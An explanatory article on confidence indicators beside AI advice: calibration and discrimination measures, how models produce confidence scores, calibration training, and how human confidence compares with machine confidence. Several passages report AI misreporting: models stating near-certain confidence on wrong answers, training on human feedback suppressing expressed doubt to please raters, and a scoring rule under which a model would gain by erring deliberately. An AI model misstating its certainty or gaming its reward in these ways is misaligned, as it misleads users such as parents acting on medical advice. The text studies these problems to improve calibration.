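# Confidence indicators on AI advice: labels, numerical scores and the costs of a decision

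## What a confidence indicator reports

A confidence indicator is anything a designer places beside an AI system's advice to show how sure the system is. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine a small child may take. The chatbot gives a dose, followed by "high confidence" in one version of the product and "85%" in another. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "advisory AI" for systems like this, which supply input and leave the decision to the human. The parent still has to decide whether to give the medicine or call a pharmacist first. The indicator helps with that decision only if the parent knows what it measures, and it doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. A score of 85% may be enough to justify trying a new recipe but not giving a child medicine without checking.

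Confidence indicators take several forms. For a study of chatbot design, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) mocked up four versions of a chatbot conversation on a phone about a medicine's side effects. One showed a confidence label (high or low) under the chatbot's reply, and another showed a confidence score (85% or 30%). A third used a check mark or warning symbol that opened to show more detail. The fourth signalled confidence only through the wording of the reply, such as "reliable sources agree" or "I can't confirm this information". Other designers highlight the doubtful phrases in a text instead of marking the whole answer. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, list numerical formats that include point values such as 75%, ranges such as 65 to 85%, and mixtures such as 75% give or take 10.

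It is often unclear what a confidence indicator refers to. "85%" most naturally means that the dose has an 85% chance of being correct, but it could also mean that 85% of the statements in the answer are correct, or that the cited source supports 85% of them. Users read it in all three ways. Dhami and Mandel distinguish "I am 85% certain", which expresses the speaker's own sureness, from "there is an 85% chance", which describes the world. A bare percentage under a chat message doesn't show which of the two the designer meant. Some scores come from the probabilities that a language model assigns to pieces of text, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that such a score need not be a probability of being correct. With a label, users also don't know the cut-point, which is the score at which the designer switches from "medium" to "high". The phrase "reliable sources agree" describes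 the evidence without giving a probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers who test confidence scores mostly treat them as the probability that the advice is correct, and compare them with how often it was. This takes many answers. If a system recommends a dose with 85% confidence, the dose is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 85% was the proper score. Over many answers, researchers can measure two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute values. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies both concepts to people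 and machines, and calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term from psychology.

Imagine two systems that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A gives every answer a confidence score of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated because the score matches its accuracy, but the score doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. System B gives each right answer 99% and each wrong answer 90%. Its scores separate the two groups completely, but they are badly calibrated because every answer scored at 90% is wrong.

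A parent who takes System B's numbers at face value will trust a 90% answer and give the wrong dose, while one who has seen enough of its answers will treat 90% as a warning. System A has no such pattern to learn. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes poor calibration, which leads the user to misread the score, from a complete lack of sensitivity, which leaves the score entirely uninformative. "Entirely" is a little strong, because a newcomer can learn from System A's 80% that one answer in five is wrong. That is worth knowing before using the system for medicines, although the score doesn't help the user find which answer is wrong.

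Calibration also holds only for the mix of questions in the test. System A would still be perfectly calibrated if it correctly answered all 50 questions about common medicines but only 30 of 50 about rare ones. The parent asking about a rare medicine would then see 80%, although the answer would have a 60% chance of being right.

### Two measures: ECE and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score, typically ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers. The average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it, is the ECE:

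ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. System A's answers all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is zero. If System B's 99% and 90% scores go into separate bins, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 1 point in the bin with the 80 right answers and 90 points in the bin with the 20 wrong ones. System B's ECE is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 90 = 18.8 points.

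But a score of exactly 90% sits on the edge between two bins. If the software puts it in the top bin with the 99% scores, that bin holds all 100 answers, with an average score of 97.2% and an accuracy of 80%, and the ECE falls to 17.2 points even though the system has not changed. Small differences in ECE between two systems may therefore come from the binning. A large gap between average confidence and accuracy is more informative, and its direction also matters. System B is overconfident because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. A system whose accuracy exceeds its average confidence is underconfident.

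AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it in terms of a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means the right answer always has the higher score. System B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, and the right answer scores higher in all of them, so its AUROC is 1. In System A every pair is a tie, which counts as half a win, so its AUROC is 0.5. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) treats values up to 0.7 as low to marginal and higher values as moderate to high, though this cutoff is a rule of thumb.

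Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same when a system inflates all of them by the same amount. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a weakness and calls ranking less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) give more weight to ranking in *Metacognitive sensitivity*. They argue that an AI system should report both its confidence in the current answer and how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because confidence that doesn't separate them is of little help.

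Discrimination seems harder to supply than calibration. A designer can fix System B by relabelling alone, changing every 99% to 100% and every 90% to 0%, but no relabelling can make System A separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone other than the parent has to do the relabelling, because the parent sees only one answer, marked 90%, and has no record from which to correct the number.

### The chance of being correct and the strength of the evidence

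A probability of 85% can rest on a lot of information or very little. If one treatment worked for 17 of the 20 patients on record and another worked for 1,700 of 2,000, the simple estimate for the next patient is 85% in both cases. If the next ten patients on each treatment then fail to respond, the first estimate drops to 17 in 30, or about 57%, while the second stays close to 85%. Evidence strength is the amount of information behind a probability, and therefore how far new information could move it. It can affect whether gathering more information is worthwhile, even though it does not change the current estimate.

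Expert bodies often use "low", "medium" and "high confidence" to describe the strength of the evidence, not the chance of being right. The best documented case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells report authors to grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to grade the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then use the two grades to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The note states that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". It has a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means 66 to 100% and "very likely" 90 to 100%, and authors should use that scale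 only when their confidence is high or very high.

The IPCC's previous assessment attached numbers to the same words. Its *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* defines "high confidence" as about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct, "medium" as about 5 out of 10 and "low" as about 2 out of 10. The 2010 guidance kept the words but dropped the numbers, so a reader who applied the old scale to a newer report would infer a probability that the IPCC had deliberately not stated.

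American intelligence agencies make the same distinction under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The directive ties words for likelihood to percentages ("likely" means 55 to 80%, a different range from the IPCC's) and uses "confidence" only for the basis of a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

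Analysts still confuse probability with confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), with information up to April 2019, describes years of revised guidance that failed to settle what a confidence level conveys. This is difficult partly because the two quantities are distinct but not independent. In the paper's invented example, analysts can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow. Judging with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot justify a probability so close to 100%. Probabilities near the middle of the scale limit confidence less. For example, a well-tested fair coin has even odds, and the evidence for those odds is very strong. An unnamed analyst in the paper blames the attempt to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".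 In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using two, with percentages for the chance that a judgement was valid and letters for confidence in the source material, but it later gave the scheme up.

Confidence indicators in chatbots have the same ambiguity. In one mock-up by Warren and colleagues, 85% replaces the "high" label, so confidence means a probability. In another, a pop-up explains that the confidence rating is based on the quality of the sources, so confidence means a rating of the evidence. A parent who reads "high confidence" under a dose cannot tell which meaning the designer intended. A percentage is clearer on this point, but it doesn't show whether it is based on 20 patients or 2,000.

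### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People who receive AI advice can over-rely on it, by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it, by rejecting right advice. Someone who accepts all 100 of System A's answers over-relies in 20 cases, and someone who rejects them all under-relies in 80. System A gives every answer the same score, so any rule based on that score alone must accept all the answers or reject them all. A user of System B who knows how often its answers are right when it reports 90% can avoid both errors.

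Counting every wrong answer a person follows as over-reliance is unfair to sensible users. Among 100 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 85%, about 15 will be wrong, so a person who follows them all will have over-relied about 15 times without necessarily making one foolish decision. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) instead write that people should ideally rely on the AI for problems where it is more accurate than they are, and on their own judgement where it is less accurate. By that standard, a parent who would work out the right dose six times in ten does well to follow a system that is right eight times in ten, even on the occasions when it turns out to be wrong.

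That comparison leaves out the pharmacist, who is slower than the chatbot and more likely to be right. It also treats all errors alike, so a wrong dose and a wrong baking time each count as one case of over-reliance.

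## How an AI system produces a confidence score

A designer has three main ways to get a number like the 85% beside the child's dose. The designer can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state how sure it is. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out a practical drawback of each: companies often hide the probabilities, repeated questions cost money, and users don't normally ask a chatbot for a score. The three methods can also give different numbers for the same answer.

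### Log-probability confidence

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw output for every token that could come next. If a question has numbered options, an evaluator can read the raw outputs for "1", "2" and "3" at the point where the model answers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%:

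p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw output for option i, and T is the temperature, a positive number the evaluator chooses. Log-probability confidence is the value of p for the option the model picked.

Suppose the model has to choose between three doses, and its raw outputs for them are 3, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the top dose gets 20.1 / 23.8, or 84%. At a temperature of 2, the exponentials are 4.5, 1.6 and 1, and the top dose gets 63%. The stated confidence changes but the answer doesn't, because dividing every output by the temperature keeps them in the same order.

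Evaluators use temperature scaling to correct models that are overconfident or underconfident. They find the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy on questions with known answers, then apply it to new questions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this for four models on two benchmarks. The best temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the unscaled probabilities were far too high. After scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2 and 7 points.

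However, the best temperature depends on the questions. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, needed a temperature of 7.8 on short factual questions and 4.5 on exam questions. If its raw outputs for three options were 12, 4 and 0, the top option would get 64% at a temperature of 7.8 and 81% at 4.5. A company that sets its chatbot's temperature using trivia questions therefore can't assume the scores will be right for questions about medicines.

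A model answering in free text might split its probability between "5 ml" and "one teaspoon", so each wording gets a low score although both give the same dose. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the score can instead be too high. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's probability is close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound.

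Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the average probability of an answer's tokens as a confidence score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Its ECE was 36 points, but its AUROC, the measure of discrimination, was 0.72, the highest of all the methods they compared. The scores were much too high, which rescaling could in principle correct, but they still put the answers in a useful order.

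Kumaran tried to avoid the problem by cutting the model's reasoning off at 95% of its length and reading the probabilities there. On hard graduate-level questions, the model had often not settled on an answer by that point, and AUROC was about 0.52. Reading the probabilities after the reasoning had finished raised AUROC only to 0.58.

### Agreement across repeated samples

A model normally picks each token at random according to the softmax probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If a designer asks for the dose 20 times and 17 of the answers agree, the confidence score is 85%. If the answers are free text, software first has to group those with the same meaning, so that "5 ml" and "one teaspoon" count as one dose. A related measure, semantic entropy, is zero when all the answers are in one group and rises as they spread over more groups.

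When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning, estimating the softmax probability by sampling takes more computation than reading it directly. With outputs of 3, 1 and 0, about 84% of samples would pick the dose with the highest output at a temperature of 1, and about 63% at a temperature of 2, so agreement also depends on the chosen temperature. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning, and agreement measures how many of them reach the same answer.

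A confidence score based on how often sampled answers agree is rough unless there are many samples. With 20 samples and a true agreement rate of 85%, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the method can't reliably distinguish 80% from 90%. More samples reduce this error, but they don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that learned a wrong dose in training may repeat it in all 20 answers and get a score of 100%.

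Tao and colleagues compared sampling with stated scores in two OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, on three sets of factual questions. Sampling takes more computation, but it was better calibrated in all six comparisons. For gpt-5-mini on PopQA questions, sampling had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11 points, against 33 for the stated score. Neither method was consistently better at discriminating between right and wrong answers, with each ahead in three of the six comparisons.

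### Verbalised confidence

To get verbalised confidence, the designer adds an instruction such as "give your confidence from 0 to 100", and the model writes a number with its answer. It generates "85" in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the number to match how often such answers are right. But the method needs only one reply, works with free text and requires no access to the model's probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found 53 papers on verbalised uncertainty published since 2022. Its own tests of five commercial models found calibration errors of up to 44% and wording that varied heavily with the conversation and subject.

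Stated scores tend to cluster on a few high numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a score from 0 to 100, and the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of the responses. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models gave a confidence score below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems. Scores were concentrated at the top of the scale even when the answers were wrong.

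Changing the prompt can improve calibration without retraining. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports better calibration when the prompt asks for probabilities over several answers instead of a single score. A model asked about a dose, for example, then has to give some probability to a second plausible dose, which leaves less for its first choice.

In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had each model play a game in which it answered questions, stated its confidence and received feedback on its scores. They then added a summary of the model's record, including any tendency to overconfidence, to the prompt for new questions. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 58% across four models and three benchmarks. Like temperature scaling, the method requires a set of questions with known answers.

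Designers can also ask a model to express its confidence in words. Tao and colleagues trained a small program on human ratings to convert the hedges in models' answers, such as "probably" and "I'm not entirely sure", into scores. When gpt-5-mini answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without special instructions, the scores for its wording had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 48 points. Instructing it to hedge when uncertain reduced the error to 34 points.

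### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran asked whether verbalised confidence is best understood as an estimate of correctness. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence in that answer. In the second stage, it saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which would show "I don't know" instead. The first stage didn't mention the second, so the later choice could not influence the ratings. Kumaran then compared how well each confidence measure predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model committed to it.

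Four models answered questions without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The questions came from a four-option version of SimpleQA and from the science and mathematics sections of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Each model rated its confidence in its answers both with labels and with numbers from 0 to 100. The ten labels ranged from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and each had a probability range beside it.

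| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated log-probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Ten-class labelled scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| 0–100 scale | 0.50 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

Log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than either kind of rating in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. This advantage doesn't come from the temperature scaling, which mainly corrects the level of the scores. Labels and numbers performed more similarly, with labels discriminating better in five combinations and numbers in three. The largest difference between them came from Gemma 4. On MMLU-Pro, it gave a score of 100 in 292 of 296 valid responses, although about 40% of those answers were wrong, and its AUROC was 0.50. When it had to choose a label instead, its AUROC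 was 0.64.

The ratings usually predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the 0–100 rating had an AUROC of 0.61 for correctness and 0.84 for whether the model would commit. Log-probabilities also predicted the decision better than correctness, by 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, so in some cases they differ less clearly from the ratings than the paper's title suggests. In the other six combinations, the difference was close to zero or negative.

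The wording of the second request strongly affected how often the models abstained. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of SimpleQA questions when the request warned that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and on 35% when it did not. The ratings predicted the decision to abstain better than correctness under both wordings.

The difference between the two AUROCs could arise even if the ratings only estimate correctness. Suppose a model's rating is an imperfect estimate of whether its answer is correct, and the model commits to the answer whenever the rating is above 70. The rating would then predict the decision perfectly, but it would predict correctness less well because some answers rated 80 are wrong.

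Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of each rating that log-probability confidence could account for. A linear regression predicted the rating from the log-probabilities, and the residual was the difference between the actual and predicted rating. Kumaran argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict neither correctness nor the decision. For the labelled scale, the residual predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed from the log-probabilities what they shared with the labels, the residual still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

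The residual kept 91% of the labels' power to predict the decision for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, but only 17% for GPT-4o on the same questions. Most of the information in GPT-4o's labels that predicted its decisions was therefore also in the log-probabilities.

The residual analysis also leaves open a version of the rival explanation. The models saw their own answer again before they rated it and again before they decided. If familiar wording made a wrong answer look more plausible on rereading, it could raise both the rating and the chance of committing. The residual would then predict the decision but not correctness, even though the rating was still a mistaken estimate of correctness. Kumaran's results rule out random noise that affects only the rating, but they don't show that the residual reflects a separate readiness to commit. The difference hardly matters to the parent reading "90%", because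 in either case part of the number doesn't indicate whether the dose is right.

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered and before it saw the request to commit or abstain. A simple classifier could use this activity to predict the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but it could predict whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some gap is expected because correctness, unlike the decision, depends on facts outside the model. Stronger evidence came from an intervention in which Kumaran isolated a pattern of activity linked to the stated ratings but not to the log-probabilities, then shifted the model's activity along it towards low confidence. This made the model abstain more often.

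The main result also held for four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode. Their labelled ratings predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But in these models log-probabilities were no longer better than stated confidence, which discriminated better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. A designer who uses a reasoning model may therefore have good reason to show a stated score, despite its faults.

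### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to give better scores. Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so this training gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani and colleagues added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

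reward = c − (q − c)²

An answer earns c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.20.

With the squared penalty, a model's average score is higher when its answer is more likely to be right. An answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average if the model reports p, while a deliberately wrong answer rated at 0% always scores exactly 0. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, rated at 50%, would score −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by making a deliberate mistake and rating it at 0%.

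Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with some of the relevant passages removed. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 40% to 63% and reduced ECE from 53 to 37 points, but the confidence scores hardly improved. A model that always claimed certainty would also have an ECE of 37 points at 63% accuracy, and the trained model's AUROC was 0.50. With the added penalty, called RLCR, ECE fell to 3 points and accuracy was almost the same, at 62%.

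Wang and colleagues found that such training can get stuck because the model learns only from the scores it produces. If it almost never outputs 40%, it has little chance to learn when 40% would be right. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on two sets of problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a preliminary round of training on examples that cover the whole range of scores. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target score halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers got a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. This trains the model to state, in a single reply, a score that partly reflects how often its sampled answers are right.

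| Study and training | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, new kinds of question | AUROC, new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: before training | 53 | 0.54 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 37 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 3 | 0.69 | 21 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues: before training | 34 | 0.72 | 47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 32 | 0.73 | 52 | 0.64 |
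| RLCR | 14 | 0.82 | 31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 9 | 0.86 | 18 | 0.71 |

Both studies found large improvements, but also errors of around 20 points on kinds of questions the training had not covered. In both, rewarding correctness alone worsened calibration on those questions. Their figures aren't directly comparable because the models and test questions differ.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the model to use the labels low, medium and high instead of a percentage. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the labels had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 16 points on mathematics, compared with 0.86 and 9 points for percentages in one-point steps. A coarse scale gives more right and wrong answers the same score, so some loss of discrimination is unsurprising.

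Training may mostly improve how a model reports information it already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal activity and concluded that a signal of confidence was present before calibration training, and that training made the model more selective in how it turned that signal into a stated score. The model was highly confident in most of its wrong answers before training, and gave wrong answers much lower scores afterward. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a more direct training signal by applying a scoring rule to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible confidence score, not just to the score it writes.

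Most of these training results come from small open models, and larger publicly available models without such training do less well. Kumaran tested a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, which had an AUROC for correctness between 0.62 and 0.68 on four benchmarks when it rated its answers with labels. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was poor at conveying its confidence through ordinary wording. None of these studies tested the flagship models of autumn 2026, whose developers may have used similar training.

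## Why people and algorithms report confidence differently

The parent could also ask a pharmacist, who might say she is "about 85% sure". She arrives at that number differently from a chatbot. She starts with a private sense of how good her evidence is, turns that into a number on a scale nobody has taught her to use, and may adjust the number for the person asking. Her 85% and the chatbot's can therefore mean different things, even if both are right equally often.

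### How a person arrives at a confidence report

People use several kinds of cue to judge their own answers. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification by the psychologist Asher Koriat. Intrinsic cues come from the task. The pharmacist knows, for example, that doses for small children are easy to get wrong. Extrinsic cues come from the circumstances, such as a noisy shop. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of answering, such as how easily the dose came to mind. According to Steyvers and Peters, Koriat has also proposed that people feel sure when the answers that occur to them agree. This resembles the sampling method for chatbots.

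The pharmacist then has to turn a feeling into a number. Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, model two ways this can go wrong. People can misjudge how reliable their evidence is, or they can rate too high or too low whatever the evidence. Two pharmacists who remember the dose equally well may therefore say 70% and 90%. If one of them always rates high, a colleague who knows this can allow for it, but a parent who has just met her has no way to know.

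A pharmacist advising a parent may also adjust her stated confidence to her listener. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) cites earlier work in which members of a group shifted their stated confidence towards each other's. Steyvers and Peters point out that, depending on a person's goals, apparent overconfidence or underconfidence can be the best policy, for example if confident mistakes have especially serious consequences. A pharmacist who fears harming a child or damaging her reputation has a reason to say 70% when she believes 85%. The parent can also judge how sure she is from her tone of voice, speed of reply and movements.

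### Human confidence and the probability of being correct

A leading theory treats confidence as the brain's estimate of the probability that a decision is correct, computed by Bayes' rule from prior knowledge and current evidence. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, tested this theory on 11 people, who each judged 4,320 briefly flashed images in two tasks. In one task, a tilted shape came from a narrow category, whose tilts had a standard deviation of 3° around the horizontal, or from a wide category with a standard deviation of 12°. Participants pressed one of eight buttons to report their choice of category and one of four confidence levels. The researchers made some images harder to read by lowering the contrast or making the shape rounder.

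The right level of confidence depends on both the apparent tilt and the quality of the image. Suppose a shape seems to be tilted by 7°. If the image is perfectly clear, there is a 76% chance that the shape came from the wide category. If the viewer's reading of the tilt has an error with a standard deviation of 10°, there is a 57% chance that it came from the narrow category, because a nearly horizontal shape could easily look tilted by 7°.

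Participants took image quality into account. A Bayesian model predicted their responses much better than a model that used only the apparent tilt. Its log-likelihood on held-out data, summed across participants, was 2,265 points higher, and a difference of 5 counts as very strong evidence. But simple formulas that combined tilt and uncertainty without computing a probability predicted the responses even better. A linear formula beat the Bayesian model by 1,398 points, even after Adler and Ma improved that model by adding random noise to its decisions. A quadratic formula also stayed ahead when they allowed for mistaken beliefs about the categories or about the viewer's own accuracy.

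Adler and Ma didn't tell participants what probability each button stood for, and the Bayesian model fitted each person's own boundaries between the four levels, so pressing "very high" at 70% didn't count against the theory. Even with this allowance, the ratings didn't follow the probability closely, at least for simple images shown for a twentieth of a second. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* reaches the same conclusion for choices among several options, although it describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

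Another proposal is that confidence mixes the chance of being correct with the precision of the underlying estimate, in proportions that differ between people. Precision is close to evidence strength. If the proposal is right, one adviser's "85% sure" describes a probability, while another's also reflects how much information she has. Adler and Ma tested a version of this mixture and found that it did worse than the linear formula by 3,478 points. But their version calculated the chance of being correct differently from the original proposal, so people may still differ in this way.

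### A human bias that neural networks share

Like people, neural networks can depart from the simple theory. When a picture becomes both more vivid and noisier, viewers become more confident even if they are no better at recognising it. RIKEN's *Artificial intelligence shares our confidence bias* (2023), a summary from the Japanese research institute, describes how a team reproduced this effect in neural networks.

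*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023) describes 100 neural networks, each with one output that classified an image, such as a handwritten digit, and another that estimated the probability that the classification was right. During training, the target for the confidence output was 1 after a right classification and 0 after a wrong one. The researchers then tested the trained networks on faint images with little noise and high-contrast images with more noise, chosen so that the networks were equally accurate on both. Their average confidence was higher for the high-contrast images, although nobody had built this bias in.

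Webb and colleagues traced the bias to the training images, which varied in contrast. They built a statistical model of those images and found that an ideal observer trained on them would show the same bias. Changing the training images also changed the networks' biases in predictable ways. On this account, the bias is a sensible response to the images a network or a person has seen, and seems irrational only under the simpler assumptions of laboratory theory.

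*Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) gives another reason why this could be rational, which is that people may consider more options than the experimenter assumes. Under the softmax formula, if two options have raw outputs of 3 and 1, the first gets 88%. Adding 1 to both outputs, as a more vivid picture might, leaves it at 88%. But if there are eight more options with outputs of 0, adding 1 to only the first two raises the first from 65% to 78%. A person who has to say whether a blurred digit is a 4 or a 6 may still be ruling out the other eight digits.

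Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One popular explanation is that confidence depends mainly on the evidence for the chosen answer and little on the evidence against it. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* disputes this explanation because it usually ranks poorly when researchers compare it with a wider range of models, including ones that add random noise to the confidence judgement. This objection does not count against the similarity between people and networks.

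That similarity is evidence against a sharp divide between human feeling and machine calculation. But these were image classifiers that learned directly from whether their own answers were right, and chatbots usually learn to talk about confidence differently.

### A learned way of speaking

Log-probability confidence is calculated by a fixed method, whereas models learn to verbalise confidence from text and feedback. In Kumaran's experiments, verbalised confidence usually tracked the decision to commit to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports the same clustering at high scores on 2,487 medical exam questions, where the models' confidence scores stayed above 80 whether or not the answer was right.

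A pharmacist who told every customer "90%" would eventually get a reputation for it. A model's developer has a reputation to lose, but the model itself does not. Training can still put similar pressure on the model. Human raters tend to mark down answers that express doubt, and Steyvers and Peters suggest that training on their preferences has made models less likely to express it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback also worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, so the damage may go beyond wording. This training adjusts a model to its raters rather than to the people who use its advice, such as the parent with the sick child.

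Developers can train a model to report confidence better without giving it a general ability to judge itself. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how far this training carries over to other questions. On a set of exam questions, one measure of discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 after training on questions from the same set, but only to 0.59 after training on school mathematics. Training on a mixture of three question sets carried over better, raising the same measure from 0.67 to 0.75 on medical questions outside the mixture.

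It is less certain that models lack the pharmacist's private access to her own thinking. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that language models predict their own behaviour better than they predict another model's, which some researchers take as a sign of introspection. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) discusses the same research and reaches the conclusion in its title. Cash and colleagues think chatbots almost certainly have no mnemonic cues, because those cues depend on feelings, but they argue this from theory, not experiment. Steyvers and Peters report firmer evidence of a different gap, which is that models are worse than people at keeping a speaker's belief separate from their own when interpreting uncertain statements.

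### People and chatbots on the same questions

Cash and colleagues gave the same tasks to people and to free versions of popular chatbots in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. Both rated their confidence in each answer and afterwards estimated how many they had got right. The error in the table is the average gap between that estimate and the true number, as a percentage of the questions, which is different from the expected calibration error. The chatbots rank in the same order by AUROC as by error.

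| Task | Error, people | Error, chatbots | AUROC, people | AUROC, chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football results | 16 | ChatGPT 9, Bard 11 | 0.52 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| Oscar winners | 18 | ChatGPT 14, Gemini 9 | 0.58 | 0.75, 0.58 |
| Guessing what a sketch shows | 12 | ChatGPT 18, Gemini 67 | 0.79 | 0.76, 0.74 |
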